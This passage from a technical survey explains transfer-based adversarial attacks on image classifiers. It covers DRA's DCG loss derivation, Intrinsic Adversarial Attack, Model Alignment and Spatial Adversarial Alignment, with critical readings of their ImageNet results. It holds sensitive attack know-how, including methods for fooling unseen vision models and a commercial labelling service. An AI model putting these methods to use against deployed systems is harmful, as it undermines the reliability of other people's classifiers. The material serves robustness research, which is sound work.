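Gradient attacks have a similar form. Without the sign function and the clipping, a targeted attack adds a multiple of $\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y_{\text{target}}|x)$ to the image, and an untargeted attack subtracts a multiple of $\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y|x)$, where $p_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the surrogate gives to label $y$. If the surrogate's gradient equalled the score, the targeted attack would be Langevin sampling without the noise, and the untargeted attack would take the same kind of steps in the opposite direction.

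The resemblance is loose. Without the noise, the process climbs towards a peak of the density instead of drawing a sample. PGD also keeps only the signs of the gradient and never moves a pixel by more than the budget. Still, the comparison gives fine-tuning the definite goal of bringing the surrogate's gradient as close as possible to the score.

### Intrinsic Adversarial Attack

Yao Zhu had already pursued the same idea with Jiacheng Sun and Zhenguo Li in *Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective* (2022). They noticed that some images fool several models when a little Gaussian noise is added, and that adversarial versions of these images transfer much better. This fits Katzir and Elovici's finding that the choice of image matters more than that of perturbation. Zhu, Sun and Li hypothesise that such images lie in low-density regions of the data distribution,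 where models have seen few training examples.

The Intrinsic Adversarial Attack (IAA) keeps the surrogate's trained weights but replaces its activation function with a smoother one and reduces the influence of the later layers. In a ResNet, it reduces that influence by scaling down the residual modules, the branches whose output each block adds to its input. These changes are meant to align the surrogate's gradient with the gradient of the joint log density, $\log p_D(x,y)$. DRA has the same goal, because $p_D(x,y) = p_D(x|y)\,p_D(y)$ and the frequency of a label, $p_D(y)$, does not depend on the image, so the joint and conditional log densities have the same gradient with respect to the image. However, DRA changes the weights, which gives it millions of numbers to adjust.

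### Deriving the DCG loss

Zhu and colleagues measure the mismatch between the two gradients with a quantity they call DCG, for the distance between the gradients of the log conditional density and of the log ground-truth class-conditional distribution:

$$\text{DCG} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\big\lVert \nabla_x \log p_\theta(y|x) - \nabla_x \log p_D(x|y) \big\rVert_2^2.$$

Expanding the square gives three terms:

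$$\text{DCG} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_x \log p_\theta(y|x) \rVert_2^2 \;-\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y|x) \cdot \nabla_x \log p_D(x|y)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_x \log p_D(x|y) \rVert_2^2.$$

The attacker can compute the first term from the surrogate. The last term does not depend on the surrogate's weights, so the attacker can ignore it during training. The middle term is difficult because it contains the unknown score.

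Integration by parts removes the score. For one label $y$, the expectation in the middle term is an integral weighted by $p_D(x|y)$. Since the gradient of a logarithm is $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, the weight cancels the denominator:

$$\int \big(\nabla_x \log p_\theta \cdot \nabla_x \log p_D\big)\, p_D \, dx = \int \nabla_x \log p_\theta \cdot \nabla_x p_D \, dx.$$

Integrating by parts along each pixel value $x_i$ then moves the derivative from the unknown density to the surrogate:

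$$\int \frac{\partial \log p_\theta}{\partial x_i}\frac{\partial p_D}{\partial x_i}\,dx = \big[\text{boundary term}\big] - \int p_D\, \frac{\partial^2 \log p_\theta}{\partial x_i^2}\,dx.$$

The boundary term is zero if the density vanishes far from the data. The sum of the second derivatives over all pixel values is the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Putting this back into the expansion gives the DCG loss:

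$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DCG}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_x \log p_\theta(y|x)\rVert_2^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{tr}\big(\nabla_x^2 \log p_\theta(y|x)\big)\big].$$

The unknown density now enters only through the averages, which the attacker can estimate from training images. Lowering the first term shortens the surrogate's input gradient at each training image. Lowering the second makes the log probability of the true label curve downwards around the image, so it falls when the image changes in a random direction. Together, these changes put training images near peaks of their own class's probability, where typical images should be.

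The derivation doesn't fully hold when the surrogate uses the ReLU activation function. Integration by parts requires a gradient without jumps, but ReLU has a kink at zero, which makes the network's input gradient jump. Automatic differentiation leaves out these jumps, so the computed loss can differ from DCG by more than a constant. Zhu and colleagues started from pretrained ResNets, DenseNets and a VGG network, all of which use ReLU. Smoother activations, like those in IAA, would avoid this problem.

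### Hutchinson's trick and the full objective

Computing the trace exactly would take about one backward pass through the network for each of an ImageNet image's 150,528 values. Hutchinson's trick uses a random estimate instead. For a random vector $v$ with $\mathbb{E}[vv^\top] = I$, and any square matrix $A$,

$$\mathbb{E}[v^\top A v] = \operatorname{tr}\big(A\,\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]\big) = \operatorname{tr}(A).$$

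The matrix $A$ with rows $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$ has trace 5. Let $v$ be a vector whose entries are each +1 or −1 at random. Then $v^\top A v$ is 7 if the entries have the same sign and 3 if they differ, so its average is also 5.

To avoid building the Hessian, the method takes the dot product of the input gradient with $v$, differentiates the result with respect to the pixels, and takes the dot product with $v$ again. Zhu and colleagues draw only one $v$ per image, so each estimate is noisy, but the noise averages out over many images.

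The full objective adds the ordinary classification loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p_\theta(y|x) + \lambda\Big(\lVert \nabla_x \log p_\theta(y|x)\rVert_2^2 + 2\,v^\top \nabla_x^2 \log p_\theta(y|x)\, v\Big)\Big].$$

They set $\lambda$ to 6 and fine-tune for 20 epochs on the ImageNet training set, using stochastic gradient descent with batches of 32 images. The learning rate starts at 0.001 and drops to 0.0001 at epoch 10. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 this way takes about 160 hours on one V100 GPU.

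### Why a perfect classifier does not minimise DCG

The score is not the gradient of an accurate classifier. Bayes' rule states that $p_D(y|x) = p_D(x|y)\,p_D(y)/p_D(x)$. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to the image gives

$$\nabla_x \log p_D(y|x) = \nabla_x \log p_D(x|y) - \nabla_x \log p_D(x).$$

The left side is the gradient of a classifier that returns the exact probability of every label. It differs from the class's score by $\nabla_x \log p_D(x)$, the score for images of all classes together. This difference is zero only where the overall density is flat.

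To illustrate the difference, suppose each "image" is a single number $x$ and there are two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Each class follows a Gaussian with variance 1, centred at its label. The exact probability of class +1 given $x$ is $1/(1+e^{-2x})$, and the derivative of its logarithm is $2/(1+e^{2x})$. The score for class +1 is $1 - x$.

| Image $x$ | Perfect classifier's gradient for class +1 | Score for class +1 |
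|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.005 | −2.00 |

The classifier's gradient and the score agree only at the boundary between the classes, $x = 0$. For $x$ above 1 they have opposite signs. Starting from $x = 2$, an untargeted attack that subtracts the classifier's gradient moves the image to the left, towards class −1, while one that subtracts the score moves it to the right. Moving right makes the image less typical of class +1, which is the attack's aim under the hypothesis, but it also makes the perfect classifier more certain that the image belongs to class +1. The same happens to every image above 1, which is half of the class.

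Targeted attacks don't have this problem. The score for class −1 is $-1-x$, which points left for every $x$ above −1, and the perfect classifier's gradient for that class also points left there.

In this example the perfect classifier has a DCG of 0.55, but a much less accurate classifier can have a lower one. For positive $x$, this second classifier gives class +1 the probability $\tfrac{\sqrt{e}}{2}e^{-(x-1)^2/2}$, and it treats negative $x$ as the mirror image. Its confidence peaks at 82% at the class mean and falls on both sides, and for positive $x$ its gradient for class +1 equals the score exactly. Its DCG is 0.28. However, it assigns every image above 2 to class −1, and its accuracy is 68%, compared with 84% for the perfect classifier.

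No classifier can bring DCG to zero here. A classifier's two probabilities add up to one, so when one rises the other falls, and their gradients never point the same way. But at $x = 2$ the scores those gradients would have to match are −1 and −3, both negative.

The example has far fewer dimensions than a photograph and fewer classes than ImageNet's 1,000, so we can't use it to estimate how often the score is misleading in a real attack. But it does show that the method doesn't follow from the hypothesis, at least for untargeted attacks, so the evidence for DRA has to come from its experiments.

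### Untargeted results on ImageNet

In the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues attacked 5,000 ImageNet validation images that every surrogate classified correctly before fine-tuning or attack. PGD took ten steps of 2/255 with a perturbation budget of 16/255. In the table below, every attack uses a ResNet-50 surrogate, which is fine-tuned only in the last column. The SGM attack passes more of the gradient through a ResNet's skip connections. The targets are all CNNs except ViT-B/16, which is a transformer.

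| Success rate (%) | PGD | MI-FGSM | SGM | IR | PGD on the DRA surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 53.0 | 64.9 | 82.7 | 82.5 | 98.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 61.3 | 73.2 | 88.4 | 85.2 | 99.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 55.6 | 73.5 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 99.6 |
| SENet-154 | 24.8 | 47.2 | 61.3 | 64.2 | 93.9 |
| Inception-V3 | 20.9 | 39.1 | 53.7 | 54.6 | 95.6 |
| Inception-V4 | 22.0 | 37.4 | 49.8 | 51.1 | 92.7 |
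| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 17.6 | 25.3 | 42.9 | 46.8 | 92.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 3.8 | 13.3 | 18.8 | 17.8 | 58.5 |

The first and last columns use the same attack, so the difference between them comes entirely from the new weights. The largest gains, of 69 to 75 percentage points, are on SENet-154 and the three Inception networks. The gain on the transformer is 55 points. The other surrogates give very similar results. Adversarial examples made on fine-tuned versions of ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201 fool the transformer 52.1% to 58.0% of the time.

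Fine-tuning used no gradients or outputs from the targets, which makes these results cleaner than MTA's. Zhu and colleagues plot success rates for several values of $\lambda$, and if they used those rates to choose 6, the targets were not completely held out. But gains this large could hardly come from tuning one number. The surrogate and all the targets were trained on ImageNet, so these experiments don't test whether DRA would work on a model with different training data.

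At the time, 58.5% was a remarkable success rate against a transformer for an attack from a CNN. Attacks that use unmodified surrogates have since achieved higher rates. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, OPS, an attack that combines image transformations with random perturbations, fools ViT 90.6% of the time from an ordinary ResNet-50 at the same budget. The test images differed, but the two set-ups seem comparable, since MI-FGSM scores 14.5% on ViT in the benchmark and 13.3% in the DRA experiments.

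### Targeted results

For targeted attacks, Zhu and colleagues ran 300 steps at the same budget of 16/255 and averaged the results over ten target labels. They compared DRA with two strong baselines. One, which they call Simple, is an iterative attack designed for targeted transfer. The other, TTP, trains a generator for each target label to make the altered images resemble that class in the surrogate's internal features.

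| Targeted success rate (%) | PGD | Simple | TTP | PGD on the DRA surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to VGG19 | 1.4 | 70.8 | 81.1 | 87.8 |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 2.7 | 57.8 | 83.7 | 94.2 |
| ResNet-50 to ShuffleNet-V2 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 54.2 | 92.1 |
| ResNet-50 to Inception-V3 | 0.6 | 15.5 | 46.5 | 75.9 |
| VGG19 to ResNet-152 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 28.6 | 80.5 |
| VGG19 to ShuffleNet-V2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 82.6 |
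| VGG19 to Inception-V3 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 14.8 | 70.6 |

The targeted results are more impressive than the untargeted ones. Fine-tuning the ResNet-50 surrogate raises the rate at which PGD makes Inception-V3 return the chosen label from almost zero to 75.9%. Merely damaging the image couldn't achieve this, because only one of the 999 wrong labels counts as a success, so the images must contain something that different networks recognise as the target class.

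VGG19 gives the clearest evidence that fine-tuning helps. It is a poor surrogate for every other method in the comparison. For example, targeted examples that TTP produces using VGG19 make ShuffleNet-V2 return the target label only 6.0% of the time. After fine-tuning, VGG19 is nearly as good a surrogate as ResNet-50. However, all the targets in this experiment are CNNs, so it doesn't show whether targeted examples also transfer to transformers.

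Targeted examples made with the fine-tuned ResNet-50 fool the original ResNet-50 97.0% of the time, compared with 100% for Simple, which attacks the original directly. This small drop doesn't matter to an attacker, who already has the original model and doesn't need to fool it.

### Other images and smaller budgets

Zhu and colleagues also tested DRA on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 images that other researchers collected later as a new test for ImageNet classifiers. Fine-tuning the ResNet-50 surrogate raised the attack success rate against Inception-V3 from 59.5% to 99.2%. DRA's lowest success rate against any target was 97.5%.

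These numbers look even better than the main results, but plain PGD also does much better here than in the main experiment, where it scored only 20.9% on the same pair of models. This is probably because the test used all 10,000 images, including those that the targets misclassify without any attack. The ImageNet-V2 results therefore confirm that DRA doesn't depend on the original validation images, but they give little evidence of how large the gain is.

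The advantage is much smaller on CIFAR-10. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, attacks from a fine-tuned ResNet-18 fooled a VGG19 62.0% of the time, compared with 43.5% for PGD and 48.4% for SGM on the original ResNet-18. It isn't clear how much of the change comes from the dataset and how much from the tighter budget, since the near-perfect scores were at 16/255.

DRA also raised success rates on adversarially trained ResNet-50s and on Google's commercial image-labelling service.

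### Combining DRA with stronger attacks

Zhu and colleagues describe DRA as compatible with other methods, and every attack they tried did better on the fine-tuned ResNet-50 than on the original. The more practical comparison is with PGD on the same fine-tuned surrogate, and here the other attacks add little or do harm:

| Success rate (%) from the DRA surrogate | SENet-154 | Inception-V3 | Inception-ResNet-V2 |
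|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PGD | 93.9 | 95.6 | 92.6 |
| ResNet-50, MI-FGSM | 92.2 | 94.1 | 91.8 |
| ResNet-50, random resizing and padding | 96.3 | 96.8 | 94.0 |
| DenseNet-121, PGD | 94.8 | 95.5 | 92.2 |
| DenseNet-121, SGM | 82.6 | 79.6 | 70.2 |

Random resizing and padding helps slightly on the harder targets. Momentum greatly improves transfer from an ordinary surrogate, but it slightly reduces transfer from the fine-tuned ResNet-50 to all eight targets. SGM lowers the DenseNet's transfer rate to Inception-ResNet-V2 by 22 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such attacks alter the surrogate's gradient and so make it match the score less closely. This explanation makes sense for SGM, which changes how the gradient passes through the network, but it is less convincing for momentum, which only averages gradients over steps.

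In this comparison, several baselines for DenseNet-121 are up to ten points lower than in the main experiment, although the models and attacks are nominally the same. For instance, MI-FGSM on DenseNet-201 drops from 89.6% to 79.6%. The results for PGD on the DRA surrogate don't change. The gaps between DRA and the baselines are usually much larger than these discrepancies, but small differences in the comparison aren't very reliable.

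DRA combined poorly with a stronger attack in an independent test. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, used a ResNet-50 to attack nine other models with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The targets included CNNs, transformers and one network built from simple fully connected layers. With a basic iterative attack, DRA lowered the targets' average accuracy from 87.8% to 48.6%. A much stronger attack, which combines momentum with noise, resizing, shifting and randomly dropped patches, reduced accuracy to 35.7% when run on the ordinary ResNet-50 but only to 51.1% when run on the DRA surrogate.

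So an attacker who has the stronger attack would do better not to fine-tune the ResNet-50. The gains from fine-tuning the surrogate and from using a stronger attack evidently overlap. Averaging gradients over many altered copies of an image may remove much the same model-specific detail as DRA's fine-tuning. The fine-tuned surrogate has also lost some accuracy.

### The cost in accuracy

Fine-tuning reduces the ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 76.1% to 61.1%. The two-Gaussian example gives reason to expect such a drop, because a classifier there could also lower its DCG by becoming less accurate. The classification loss in the objective limits the drop.

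Zhu and colleagues compared DRA with three other ways of fine-tuning a ResNet-50, all of which aim to make it a better classifier. AugMix and AutoAugment vary the training images, while MEAL V2 trains the network on the outputs of other networks.

| ResNet-50 surrogate | Accuracy on clean images (%) | PGD success on VGG19 (%) | PGD success on Inception-V3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1 | 53.0 | 20.9 |
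| AugMix | 77.5 | 55.9 | 27.7 |
| AutoAugment | 77.6 | 50.2 | 16.5 |
| MEAL V2 | 80.7 | 42.4 | 19.4 |
| DRA | 61.1 | 98.3 | 95.6 |

The most accurate version is the worst surrogate for VGG19, and the least accurate is by far the best for both targets. Miller and Vosoughi's undertrained surrogates also combined lower accuracy with better transfer. These results don't show that low accuracy itself helps. Among the first four rows, a more accurate classifier is sometimes a better surrogate and sometimes a worse one, so accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to choosing a surrogate.

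### Is it really the distribution?

Zhu and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence that DRA works for the reason they propose. When PGD starts from a plain grey image and a class label, it produces recognisable features of the class on the fine-tuned surrogate, but what looks like noise on an ordinary one. With a budget of 32/255, it gives a tree frog the texture of corn on the fine-tuned surrogate. We would expect these results if the surrogate's gradient had moved closer to the score, and they fit the strong targeted results.

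They also used a detector called Energy to measure whether untargeted examples leave the data distribution. It scored DRA's examples as more out-of-distribution than PGD's. But Energy computes its score from a classifier's outputs, so an image that confuses classifiers will tend to score as out-of-distribution whatever its true density. A separately trained density model would give a fairer test.

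When PGD attacks the same image on two ordinary networks, the correlation between the two perturbations is close to zero. When both networks have been fine-tuned with DRA, the correlation is clearly higher, so fine-tuning does pull different surrogates towards a common direction. However, the attacker needs a surrogate that agrees with an ordinary target, and this measurement only compares fine-tuned surrogates with each other.

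Varying $\lambda$ gives the most direct evidence. With a negative $\lambda$, fine-tuning increases DCG, and transfer drops sharply. Positive values improve transfer up to a point, after which it declines. This shows that the DCG loss affects transfer, but not that it does so by matching the surrogate's gradient to the score. For example, the first term of the loss penalises long input gradients, so DRA may work partly by smoothing the surrogate.

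Another explanation involves neither. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, analysed IAA under two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the network's logits, the raw outputs it converts into probabilities, are locally linear in the pixels. The second is that the gradients of different classes' logits are at right angles and have the same squared length, $\kappa$. Under these assumptions, IAA's objective roughly amounts to evening out the probabilities of the wrong classes.

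The same assumptions lead to a similar result for DRA. Writing $p_i$ for the probability of class $i$, the DCG loss on one image becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DCG}} = \kappa\Big[3\sum_{i \neq y} p_i^2 - (1-p_y)(1+3p_y)\Big].$$

For a given $\kappa$ and a given probability of the true label, this is lowest when all the wrong classes have equal probabilities.

Evening out the probabilities of the wrong classes changes the direction of an untargeted attack. If an ordinary surrogate puts all its remaining probability on one wrong class, the attack puts as much weight on raising that class's logit as on lowering the true one's. Zhang and colleagues point out that different networks may rank different classes second, so the half of the attack that raises the wrong class's logit may be wasted on the target. If the remaining probability is spread evenly over 999 classes, the attack concentrates on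 lowering the true class, which is the same for every target. This could account for much of DRA's untargeted success even if pushing images out of their distribution plays no part. It explains the targeted results less easily, because a targeted attack has to build up the features of one chosen class.

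## What happens when a surrogate is fine-tuned to agree with a second model?

DRA takes its training signal from the data alone. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (Ma, Farahmand and colleagues, 2023) uses a reference model, as MTA does, but much more simply. Its method, Model Alignment, fine-tunes a pretrained surrogate for one epoch so that its predictions match those of an independently trained reference model, called a witness. It needs no labels, no second derivatives and no attack during training.

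The idea rests on the hypothesis that classifiers use two kinds of features. Some are features people would recognise, such as the shape of a bus, and different networks learn much the same ones. Others are patterns too faint for people to see, and these vary with the architecture, the optimiser and the random starting weights. Ma and colleagues expect a surrogate fine-tuned to reproduce another network's outputs to rely more on the features both networks share, so attacks on it should transfer better.

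### The alignment loss

In its general form, the alignment loss is a distance between the two networks' outputs at some chosen layer. The main experiments use the final layer, where each network gives a probability for every label, and measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Writing $p_w$ for the reference model's probabilities and $p_s$ for the surrogate's,

$$\ell_a(x) = \sum_i p_{w,i}(x)\, \log \frac{p_{w,i}(x)}{p_{s,i}(x)}.$$

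The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. It is large when the surrogate gives almost no probability to a label that the reference model finds likely. (KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. The order here is the usual one for training on another network's outputs, or "soft labels", which is how Ma and colleagues describe the method.) With a batch $\mathcal{B}$ of images and a set $\Theta$ of reference models, each update of the surrogate's weights is

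$$\theta_s \leftarrow \theta_s - \eta\, \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|\,|\Theta|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_{w \in \Theta} \nabla_{\theta_s} \ell_a(x),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The reference models stay fixed.

Take a photograph of a school bus and only three possible labels:

| | School bus | Lorry | Tree frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Surrogate before the step | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
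| Surrogate after the step | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Before the step, the loss is $0.70\ln\tfrac{0.70}{0.90} + 0.25\ln\tfrac{0.25}{0.05} + 0.05\ln 1 = -0.176 + 0.402 + 0 = 0.226$. Its derivative with respect to the surrogate's logits is $p_s - p_w = (0.20, -0.20, 0)$, so gradient descent lowers the logit for "school bus" and raises the one for "lorry". A step of size 1 on the logits gives the last row of the table and reduces the loss to 0.151. Training on the true label would instead have made the surrogate even more confident about the bus, because the derivative of that loss is $p_s - (1, 0, 0) = (-0.10, 0.05, 0.05)$.

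The loss compares only the models' outputs, so unlike MTA's objective, it does not directly align the surrogate's input gradient with the reference model's. Matching outputs on more than a million training images has a modest, indirect effect on the gradient. The cosine between the gradients of a ResNet-50 surrogate and a ResNet-18 reference rose from 0.043 to 0.096.

### Which pairs of models gain

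Ma and colleagues trained six CNNs and four transformers on ImageNet and tried many combinations of surrogate, reference model and target. The transformers were three sizes of ViT (T, S and B, from smallest to largest) and Swin, which restricts attention to local windows. The attack was untargeted PGD with 20 steps of 1/255 and a perturbation limit of 4/255, a quarter of the usual one. For each surrogate and target, they used 1,000 images that both models classified correctly and for which a direct attack on each model could succeed. All results are averages of three runs.

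This test is stricter than most in this field, but they tried three learning rates, and if they chose between them by success on the targets, the targets were not fully held out. Some targets also have the same architecture as the reference model, and may even be the same network.

The rows marked "none" below give success rates before alignment, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

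| Surrogate | Reference model | ResNet-50 | VGG19 | Inception-v3 | ViT-S/16 | ViT-B/16 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 61.5 | 43.5 | 36.1 | 21.5 | 18.9 | 22.7 |
| | ResNet-18 | +26.6 | +24.4 | +19.2 | +2.9 | +1.6 | +9.6 |
| | ResNet-50 | +9.9 | +6.6 | +4.8 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +2.7 |
| | DenseNet-121 | +10.8 | +8.4 | +7.2 | +2.0 | +0.4 | +2.6 |
| | ViT-B/16 | −19.4 | −10.0 | −8.5 | −2.7 | −1.1 | −4.2 |
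| | Swin | −16.2 | −7.3 | −5.5 | −2.9 | −2.4 | −2.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | none | 19.7 | 21.8 | 21.5 | 44.6 | 51.3 | 21.2 |
| | ResNet-50 | +12.9 | +14.8 | +15.8 | +37.2 | +29.2 | +21.2 |
| | ViT-T/16 | +9.7 | +10.7 | +9.9 | +45.0 | +34.7 | +20.0 |
| | ViT-B/16 | +2.0 | +4.8 | +4.5 | +23.1 | +21.9 | +6.3 |
| | Swin | +5.8 | +8.1 | +7.3 | +36.5 | +28.6 | +14.6 |

Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 surrogate to agree with ResNet-18 raises its attack success rate on VGG19 from 43.5% to 67.9%. Attacks on an ordinary ResNet-18 fool VGG19 only 43.0% of the time, so the surrogate isn't just inheriting better gradients. Attacking the aligned network also works better than attacking both original networks together.

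Alignment barely helps against ViT-B/16, with a gain of only 1.6 points. Before alignment, all six CNNs fool this target between 17.7% and 20.6% of the time. These rates are so similar across such different surrogates that they look like a minimum, made up of images so close to the transformer's decision boundary that almost any perturbation would change the label.

Aligning the ViT-B/16 surrogate with any of the reference models improves its attacks, most of all against transformers. With a ResNet-50 as the reference, success rises by 12 to 18 points on the CNNs and by 21 to 43 on the transformers. The largest gain is on the small ViT-T/16, from 36.4% to 79.9%. The gradient of an ordinary ViT-B/16 seems to contain a lot of detail specific to that model, and training it to match almost any other network probably removes some of that detail. If alignment worked instead by making the surrogate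 resemble its reference, the ResNet-50 should have helped most against CNNs.

A small experiment on photographs of car models is consistent with this. Ma and colleagues aligned a Swin surrogate with a ResNet-50, and the success rate of its adversarial examples against a ViT-B target rose from 17.6% to 50.7%. On food photographs, aligning a ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-B, a modern CNN, raised the success rate against ViT-B only from 12.4% to 16.2%.

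Alignment keeps most of its benefit under stronger attacks. With the budget doubled to 8/255 and 40 steps, MI-FGSM on the ResNet-50 aligned with ResNet-18 fooled VGG19 91.4% of the time, up from 71.5% before alignment. With random resizing and padding, success on Swin rose from 43.2% to 65.0%. This is more encouraging than DRA's result, where the surrogate did worse than the ordinary one under a strong combined attack, although Ma and colleagues mostly added one refinement at a time.

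Wang and colleagues re-tested Model Alignment in their benchmark, again from a ResNet-50 but with a perturbation limit of 16/255. It reached 95.8% on VGG-16, 83.5% on Inception-v3 and 38.4% on ViT, compared with 57.9%, 37.4% and 14.5% for MI-FGSM on the ordinary ResNet-50. So alignment can help a CNN surrogate against a transformer when the perturbation is large enough. DRA is much more effective, reaching 75.3% on the same ViT without a reference model.

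### Why would a transformer reference hurt a CNN?

When a ResNet-50 surrogate is fine-tuned to agree with a ViT-B/16, its adversarial examples become less effective against every target, including ViT-B/16. The losses are largest on the targets where the surrogate was strongest before fine-tuning, reaching 19 points on ResNet-50.

Ma and colleagues point to earlier work showing that it takes more of a ResNet's layers to reproduce what a ViT computes in its early layers than the other way round, so it may be easier for a ViT to match a CNN than for a CNN to match a ViT. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) also cites evidence that CNNs and transformer-type networks have markedly different weaknesses, but that difference is the same in both directions, so it would not be enough on its own to explain why the results differ by direction.

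If a ResNet can't match a ViT, that would explain why alignment doesn't help, but not why it makes the surrogate much worse. Perhaps the ResNet learns to match the ViT's probabilities on the training images in its own way, and picks up new quirks that no other network shares.

The two groups of reference models also differed in how they were trained. Ma and colleagues trained their CNNs for 90 epochs with plain cropping and flipping. They trained their transformers for 300 epochs with a different optimiser, smoothed labels, and two augmentations that blend pairs of images, Mixup and CutMix. A network trained on blended images and smoothed labels may well spread its probabilities differently, and the surrogate learns only from those probabilities. To separate the effect of architecture from that of training, one would have to train a transformer and a CNN by the same recipe and use each as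 the reference.

### Smaller reference models work better

The size of the reference model matters a great deal. Here is how a ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 surrogate's success on three CNN targets changes with the reference:

| Surrogate | Reference model | VGG19 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | +24.4 | +27.9 | +19.2 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | +6.6 | +9.0 | +4.8 |
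| ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | +3.6 | +4.4 | +3.6 |
| ResNet-101 | ResNet-18 | +29.6 | +33.2 | +28.4 |
| ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | +13.5 | +17.1 | +10.4 |

Fine-tuning a surrogate to agree with a larger reference model does not usefully improve transfer. A ResNet-18 surrogate gains 0.8 points on VGG19 with a ResNet-50 reference and loses 1.8 with a ResNet-101. Smaller references also work better for transformers. A ViT-B/16 surrogate gains most from a ViT-T/16 reference, less from ViT-S/16, and least from another ViT-B/16.

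Ma and colleagues suggest that a small network lacks the capacity to learn many faint patterns, so it concentrates on the recognisable ones and passes those on. This is plausible, but they offer it only as an interpretation. A small network's predictions are also usually less confident, so its soft labels may be softer, and the smoothing this causes could by itself explain much of the benefit. Parameter count is also a crude measure of capacity. VGG19 has by far the most parameters of the six CNNs, yet it is about as good a reference for the ResNet-50 as another ResNet-50.

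Matching an earlier layer can also help, but the gain depends on how the features are compared. With a ResNet-18 reference, one loss used the layer before the classifier to compare how similar images are to one another. It did as well as the KL loss on VGG19 (+24.7 points) and better on ViT-T/16 (+10.1, compared with +5.5). A loss that matches that layer's features directly gained only 5.4 points on VGG19.

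### Several reference models

Adding reference models improved MTA considerably, but it improves Model Alignment only slightly. Ma and colleagues aligned a ResNet-50 with one to four independently trained ResNet-18s. Using four instead of one raised the gain on VGG19 from 24.4 points to 25.1, on Inception-v3 from 19.2 to 21.8, and on ViT-B/16 from 1.6 to 3.8.

This is unsurprising given the form of the loss. Only the term $-\sum_i p_{w,i}\log p_{s,i}$ depends on the surrogate, and it is linear in the reference model's probabilities. Averaging the loss over several reference models therefore gives the surrogate the same gradient as using a single reference model that outputs their average probabilities. Four ResNet-18s that differ only in their random initialization will mostly output similar probabilities, so their average differs little from any one of them. MTA's reference models can't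 be replaced by one averaged model in this way, because each contributes its own input gradient to the objective.

More varied reference models did not solve the problem. Adding an Inception-v3 and a ViT-S/16 to a ResNet-50 reference had these effects on the ResNet-50 surrogate:

| Success rate (%) | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG19 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | ViT-S/16 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
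| ResNet-50 as reference | 54.1 | 71.4 | 50.1 | 59.6 | 40.8 | 22.2 | 25.3 |
| All three as references | 51.2 | 66.3 | 48.7 | 59.8 | 44.2 | 23.9 | 25.6 |

With the larger set of reference models, results improve by more than 0.3 points on only two of the seven targets, Inception-v3 and ViT-S/16, whose architectures had just been added to the set. On the other five, they range from slightly better to five points worse. Ma and colleagues conclude that diversity matters, but the larger set doesn't help an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture.

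### Spatial Adversarial Alignment

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* that transfer from CNNs to transformers is poor because Model Alignment compares only the final predictions, and only on clean images. Their method, SAA, keeps that comparison as a "global" loss and adds two more losses.

The local loss compares the networks region by region. A ResNet-50 reduces a photograph to a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors, averages them, and passes the average to its classifier layer. SAA passes each of the 49 vectors through the classifier layer separately, which gives a prediction for every region. A transformer's patches provide the same kind of grid, which SAA resizes to match. The reference model's top label for region $q$, written $\hat{y}_w^{[q]}$, then serves as the correct answer for the surrogate's prediction $z_s^{[q]}$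 in that region:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}}(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{q=1}^{HW} \text{CE}\big(z_s^{[q]}(x),\, \hat{y}_w^{[q]}\big),$$

where $HW$ is the number of regions and CE is the cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss.

For the adversarial loss, SAA first attacks the surrogate during training. It takes PGD-style steps that push the surrogate's prediction on the altered image $x_{adv}$ away from the reference model's prediction on the clean one. It then applies the global and local losses to $x_{adv}$. The full objective, with the weights that Chen and colleagues chose, is

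$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAA}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{global}}(x) + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}}(x) + 0.02\,\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}}(x_{adv}) + 0.02\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}}(x_{adv})\big].$$

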